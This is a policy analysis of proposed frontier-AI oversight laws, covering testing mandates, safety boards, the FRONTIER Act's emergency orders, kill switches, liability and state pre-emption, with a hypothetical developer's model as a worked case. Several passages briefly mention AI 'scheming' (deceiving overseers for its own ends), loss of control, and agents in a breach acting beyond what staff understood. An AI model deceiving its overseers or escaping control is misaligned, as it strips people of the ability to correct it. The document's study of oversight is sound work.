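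In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill's central term covers loss of control, hostile states using AI as a weapon, danger to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" and serious damage to competition or civil liberties. Scheming here means roughly that a system deceives its overseers to pursue its own ends. This broad definition could cover the Hugging Face breach and much of the slow loss of control, but it could also let an official treat a successful product as a threat because competitors were losing customers to it. Obernolte's complaint about "poorly defined" dangers would apply to the last part of that list, but much less to the first three.

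Legislators could start with a short list and add to it, but the current laws make that slow. California's technology department must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not add a route or lower the number of casualties. New York and Illinois require periodic reports that may recommend changes to the law, but only the legislature can make them.

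The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Congress could use the same procedure to update the list of harms more quickly. An agency that saw a new danger in its incident reports could propose adding it to the list, and Congress would still decide whether to add it.

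How broad a definition should be also depends on what happens when a model meets it. Reporting a harmless incident takes a developer's staff a few days, whereas halting a harmless model deprives customers of a service they rely on and may let competitors catch up with the developer. The FRONTIER Act therefore uses a broad definition for reports and a narrow one for emergency orders. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the result as a government that can "see a lot, but still only act on large events". This seems sensible for the first few years of a new law, since the reports would show which harms the narrow definition had missed.

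## Powers proposed in place of a licence

Most of the AI safety bills before Congress in late 2026 would let a developer release a frontier model without asking permission, but would let somebody stop it or penalise the developer later. They differ on who decides, when, who has to prove what, and what happens if the government does nothing. The table runs roughly from a ban to a voluntary promise and includes a licence for comparison.

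| Proposal | Who decides | When | Who must prove what | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban and pause (Sanders and Casar) | Congress, then a new agency | Before development | Unsettled until the agency writes its rules | Advanced development stays illegal |
| Licence | Licensing board | Before training or release | Developer proves the model is safe enough | No release |
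| Compulsory testing (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department tests, developer decides | Before release | Developer shows that it cooperated | Probably released |
| Safety board (Warner) | Developer, unless officials can extend the wait | 45 days before release | Developer gives the board access | Released after 45 days |
| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | Commerce secretary, with later court review | Any time | Secretary shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Released |
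| Restriction or recall (European Union) | European Commission | Mainly after release | Commission justifies the measure | Stays on sale |
| Court order (Anthropic's draft) | Federal judge | Before or after release | Commerce Department shows a listed near-term risk | Released |
| Shutdown order (AI Kill Switch Act) | Homeland security secretary | After a catastrophic incident | Secretary links the system to the incident | Stays on |
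| Outside audits (Illinois) | Auditor reports, developer decides | Periodically | Developer shows that it follows its safety plan | Released |
| Damages (Hawley and Murphy) | Court | After harm | Victim proves recklessness | Released |
| Optional private regulators (Dean Ball) | A private body the developer chooses | While the developer takes part | Developer meets the body's standards | Released |
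| White House accord | The company | When it chooses | Nobody has to prove anything to the government | Released |

### Bans and conditions on release

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would at first be stricter than a licence, because developers could not apply for permission. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who evaded the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the right to exist.

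If Congress passed the bill but never funded the agency, the pause would continue indefinitely. An administration that disliked the pause could quickly open a small agency with lenient rules. The bill's effect would depend heavily on who was president. The agency's reviews might amount to licensing, but only if developers had to pass them before resuming work, which is unclear from the summary.

Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes closer to a licence, though it does not require one. It would forbid anyone to release a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. The developer would have to give the department whatever it needed for its tests, which could include the code, training data and parameters. A developer that refused, or released the system anyway,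 would be fined at least $1 million a day. The prohibition would cover open-weight models but not internal use.

However, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated could release the model the next day, however alarming the report. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, and it does not say whether a developer that releases a model before the tests finish still counts as having taken part. If the department could make developers wait for the results, slow testing could block a release, giving the department a veto that Congress never debated. A sixty-day limit on testing would remove this doubt.

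The testing programme could also lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that included recommendations on licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", Roll Call reported. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, thinks testing before release is important but "not enough" without reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The bill would not create a permanent system for those reports.

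Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed giving officials access to each model a fixed number of days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises one of his bills, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's parameters at least 21 days before release. A risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would oversee the dangers more generally. The bill he took to the Senate floor in September would set up a safety board with access to models 45 days before release.

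A fixed wait is only advance notice, but it becomes a licence if officials can extend it until they are satisfied. The penalty also affects whether a developer will wait. Under the 21-day bill, the minimum fine is $100,000 for each day that a model stays available. If Hobart, the imaginary developer, lost $2.5 million per day of delay, the 21-day wait would cost it $52.5 million. If it ignored the law instead, fines at the minimum rate would take 525 days to reach that amount.

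### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under Representative Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a statement with the Commerce Department. The statement would give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives does not let officials refuse a statement, so the Act would create a register rather than a licensing system.

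The bill does require inspectors to be licensed. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the department. The verifier would have access to the company's records and staff and would report at least every six months, covering internal use as well as released models. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. It could recommend changes but not stop a model.

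The secretary could stop a model, including during training or internal use. Suppose he serves Hobart with a provisional order on 1 March. He would have to warn Hobart first and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger left no time. Hobart would have until 11 March to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If Hobart requested the hearing on the last day, the secretary would have until 10 April to decide.

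The provisional order would expire by 15 April. Before then, the secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, so Hobart might not get its model back until 14 July, 135 days after the first order. The final order would then lapse unless he renewed it, which he could do for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding based on the facts at that date.

No court could review the provisional order until the final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Hobart could therefore lose 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. After that, the federal district court in Washington would have to move quickly, but it could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that wilfully disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day, and its executives could go to prison for up to ten years.

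The secretary could forbid particular uses or customers, or allow access only with certain safeguards, without shutting down the whole model. Hospitals, for example, could keep using Hobart's model to find flaws in their own networks while anonymous customers lost access. Unless the secretary exempted them, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so that a developer could not escape the order with a little fine-tuning.

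The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a future secretary could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did then, and argue that the limit did not apply. Anthropic's draft appears to close this gap, because according to Baker Botts it would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

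The European Union already has a comparable power under its AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Before requiring any of these measures, it can discuss remedies with the company and make the company's promises binding. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

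The Commission does not have to show that a disaster is imminent, so it can act earlier than the commerce secretary could under the FRONTIER Act. But companies do not need its approval to release a model, and they can keep selling it unless the Commission intervenes.

### Whether an official or a judge should decide

Baker Botts reports that under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model's release or use, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. *Freedman v. Maryland* placed a similar burden on film censors.

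Ted Cruz made a similar argument against Warner's AI bill. On 29 September Warner tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. He disliked the authority the bill would give officials and preferred to rely on independent judges. He also wanted it to deal with state AI laws. Two other Warner bills passed the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. Warner did not intend to give up on the AI bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

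The suspension of Anthropic's models strengthens Cruz's case for judges. The commerce secretary acted without publishing a test, and he can be dismissed by a president who may have favourites among AI companies. A federal judge is appointed for life, hears both sides and usually has to give reasons.

But a judge cannot act until somebody brings a case. If the administration wants to protect a company, or nobody in the department notices the danger, the judge never sees the evidence. Judges also know no more about frontier models than officials do, and would have to choose between each side's experts. A compromise would let an official stop a model for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The FRONTIER Act is a version of this, but it gives the official 45 days, and the judge reviews the official's decision rather than making one.

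The bill Cruz was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar revised one that those two had introduced in 2023. In a report carried by Business Standard, Reuters said it could not establish what "reasonable" precautions meant in the bill. The negotiators had not decided how much power the government should have, but they were considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release.

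On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that his committee could not consider the bill until the weeks after the election.

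The negotiators also faced criticism from senators outside the talks. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner said that much of the bill concerned reporting after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. President Trump thought existing law already gave the government enough power. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters he did not see a solution that would reach a vote. A stronger bill might have won over Warner and Cantwell, but it would have made Trump's signature even less likely.

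### One model under three laws

Hobart plans to launch a new model on 1 December. On 17 November, its testers find that the model succeeds in 60 per cent of simulated attacks on company networks, far more than they expected. They disagree about what this means. One expert puts the chance of a billion-dollar attack in the coming year at 0.12 per cent, and another at 12 per cent.

If deployment required a licence, Hobart would have to report the result to the licensing board and could not launch on 1 December without the board's approval. It would have to show that its safeguards would keep criminals from using the model. If the board could not decide which expert was right, the model would stay off the market. The board might let vetted security teams use the model immediately and postpone the wider release. But if the board had too few staff to review new evidence in two weeks, Hobart would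 have to wait even if its safeguards were excellent.

Under Warner's bill, the safety board would have had access since 17 October, so its own testers would have had a month to find the problem and might have found it before Hobart did. That is an advantage over a law under which officials learn of a danger only after the developer discovers it. But if the board could only advise Hobart, the company could still release the model on schedule. If the board could order a delay, its officials would have the kind of authority that Cruz opposed, and the result would be close to a licence.

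The bill would also have to deal with repairs. Suppose Hobart spends the two weeks retraining the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. If the repaired version counted as a new model, Hobart would have to wait another 45 days to release it, even though it could release the dangerous version on 1 December. The law should let a developer release a safer version without another 45-day wait.

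Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator who learned of the result on 17 November and considered the risk imminent would have to tell the Commerce Department by 20 November. The department would then have eleven days, including Thanksgiving, to decide whether to go to court and, if it did, to persuade a judge that a billion-dollar attack was a foreseeable, near-term risk. The judge would probably halt the release if they believed the second expert, but would probably let it go ahead if they could not choose between the experts, because the government normally has to prove its case when it asks for such an order.

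Given the same uncertainty, a licence would therefore block the model, while Anthropic's draft would allow its release. Which mistake is worse depends partly on how Hobart plans to release the model. A judge who is persuaded on 4 December can still prevent most of the harm if the model runs only on Hobart's servers, but not if Hobart published the parameters on 1 December. Congress could put the burden of proof on the government for hosted models and on the developer for open-weight ones, although developers who share their work would then face the heavier burden.

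### Powers that apply after the harm

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down, which could include cutting off users, WLRN reports. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

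Because an incident has already happened, officials do not have to rely on a disputed forecast. A shutdown would help if AI agents were still spreading through a hospital's network, but it would do little if a model had already told someone how to make a virus. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, it would also have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act would not let officials use another law to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentioned the emergency-order procedure.

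Hawley's other plan relies on lawsuits, which he had preferred to a new agency at the 2023 hearing. His bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make AI companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. He also wants criminal hacking penalties to apply clearly to both companies and users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

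Recklessness is hard to prove because a victim generally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. After the Hugging Face breach, a victim's lawyers would have pointed to the warnings that OpenAI's staff received in late May and on 27 June. OpenAI could have replied that its staff did not understand what the agents were doing. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Ohm also pointed out that some criminal laws, written with human offenders in mind, require proof of intent.

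Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win in court, but they still could not collect more than the company has. That limit was one of Shavell's reasons for regulating very large risks in advance. Hawley's approach therefore suits a breach like Hugging Face's better than a pandemic.

### Audits and promises

Illinois requires large developers to have outside audits. California's SB 53 makes them publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required an audit every year.

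The FRONTIER Act shows how Congress could make such audits more independent. An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish the report, though it could remove trade secrets and security details. Even so, a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework. The bill's licensed verifiers would partly fix this, because they would judge whether very large developers' frameworks were adequate.

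Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, proposed private regulators that developers could join voluntarily. The government would authorise these regulators and could revoke the authorisation of any that did their work badly. A developer that met its regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

Optional regulation avoids forcing an expensive system on a small company, and several bodies could try different standards. But a developer would tend to choose the most lenient body, so the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator. The legal protection could also remove one of the developer's reasons to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the very large developers it covers to hire a verifier, and would give the protection from lawsuits to the verifier. A victim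 could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, but could still sue the developer.

The White House accord is the least demanding on developers. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. Roll Call reports that it describes "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt and declares each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it and officials cannot use it to stop a release.

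Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at Hawley's hearing the next day that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments that might prove to be "empty declarations". Ohm told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices to hold AI companies to account. If a company told customers that it followed the accord but did not, the commission might be able to act against it for deception. A company could avoid that risk by promising less.

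### Whether state laws would survive

The FRONTIER Act has lost some support among Democrats and AI safety advocates because of pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill they introduced in July has no time limit, although in September Roll Call was still reporting a three-year limit. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports.

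States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. But they could not use licensing to address catastrophic risks, because the federal bill expressly covers any state "approval" needed to develop or release a model. New York's licensing bill would therefore probably have no effect even if it passed. The word "new" in the federal bill might protect laws that states had already enacted, such as SB 53, but that bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and lawyers could argue about which reading Congress intended.

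A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. The saving is fairly small so far, because California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk and a company can use much of the same paperwork in all three. The saving would grow if other states passed conflicting laws. But Congress might replace working state laws with a weaker federal one, and Cantwell opposes pre-emption in that case. The negotiators' unfinished Senate bill would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their laws.

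After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began revising the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a state could demand a report within 24 hours but could not allow a week. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

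Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her revision would make the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it removes much of what Republicans would get in exchange for new federal rules. Cruz, for one, made state laws a condition of his support in September, and Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

The companies may put some pressure on Republicans to compromise. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. If several of them pass strict and conflicting laws, a federal minimum will not give developers the single set of rules they want, but it might lead some states to decide they do not need their own. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, enters the House in January and wants federal safety standards that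 outsiders verify. Any bill not passed by then will expire, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers whether or not Obernolte joins her.
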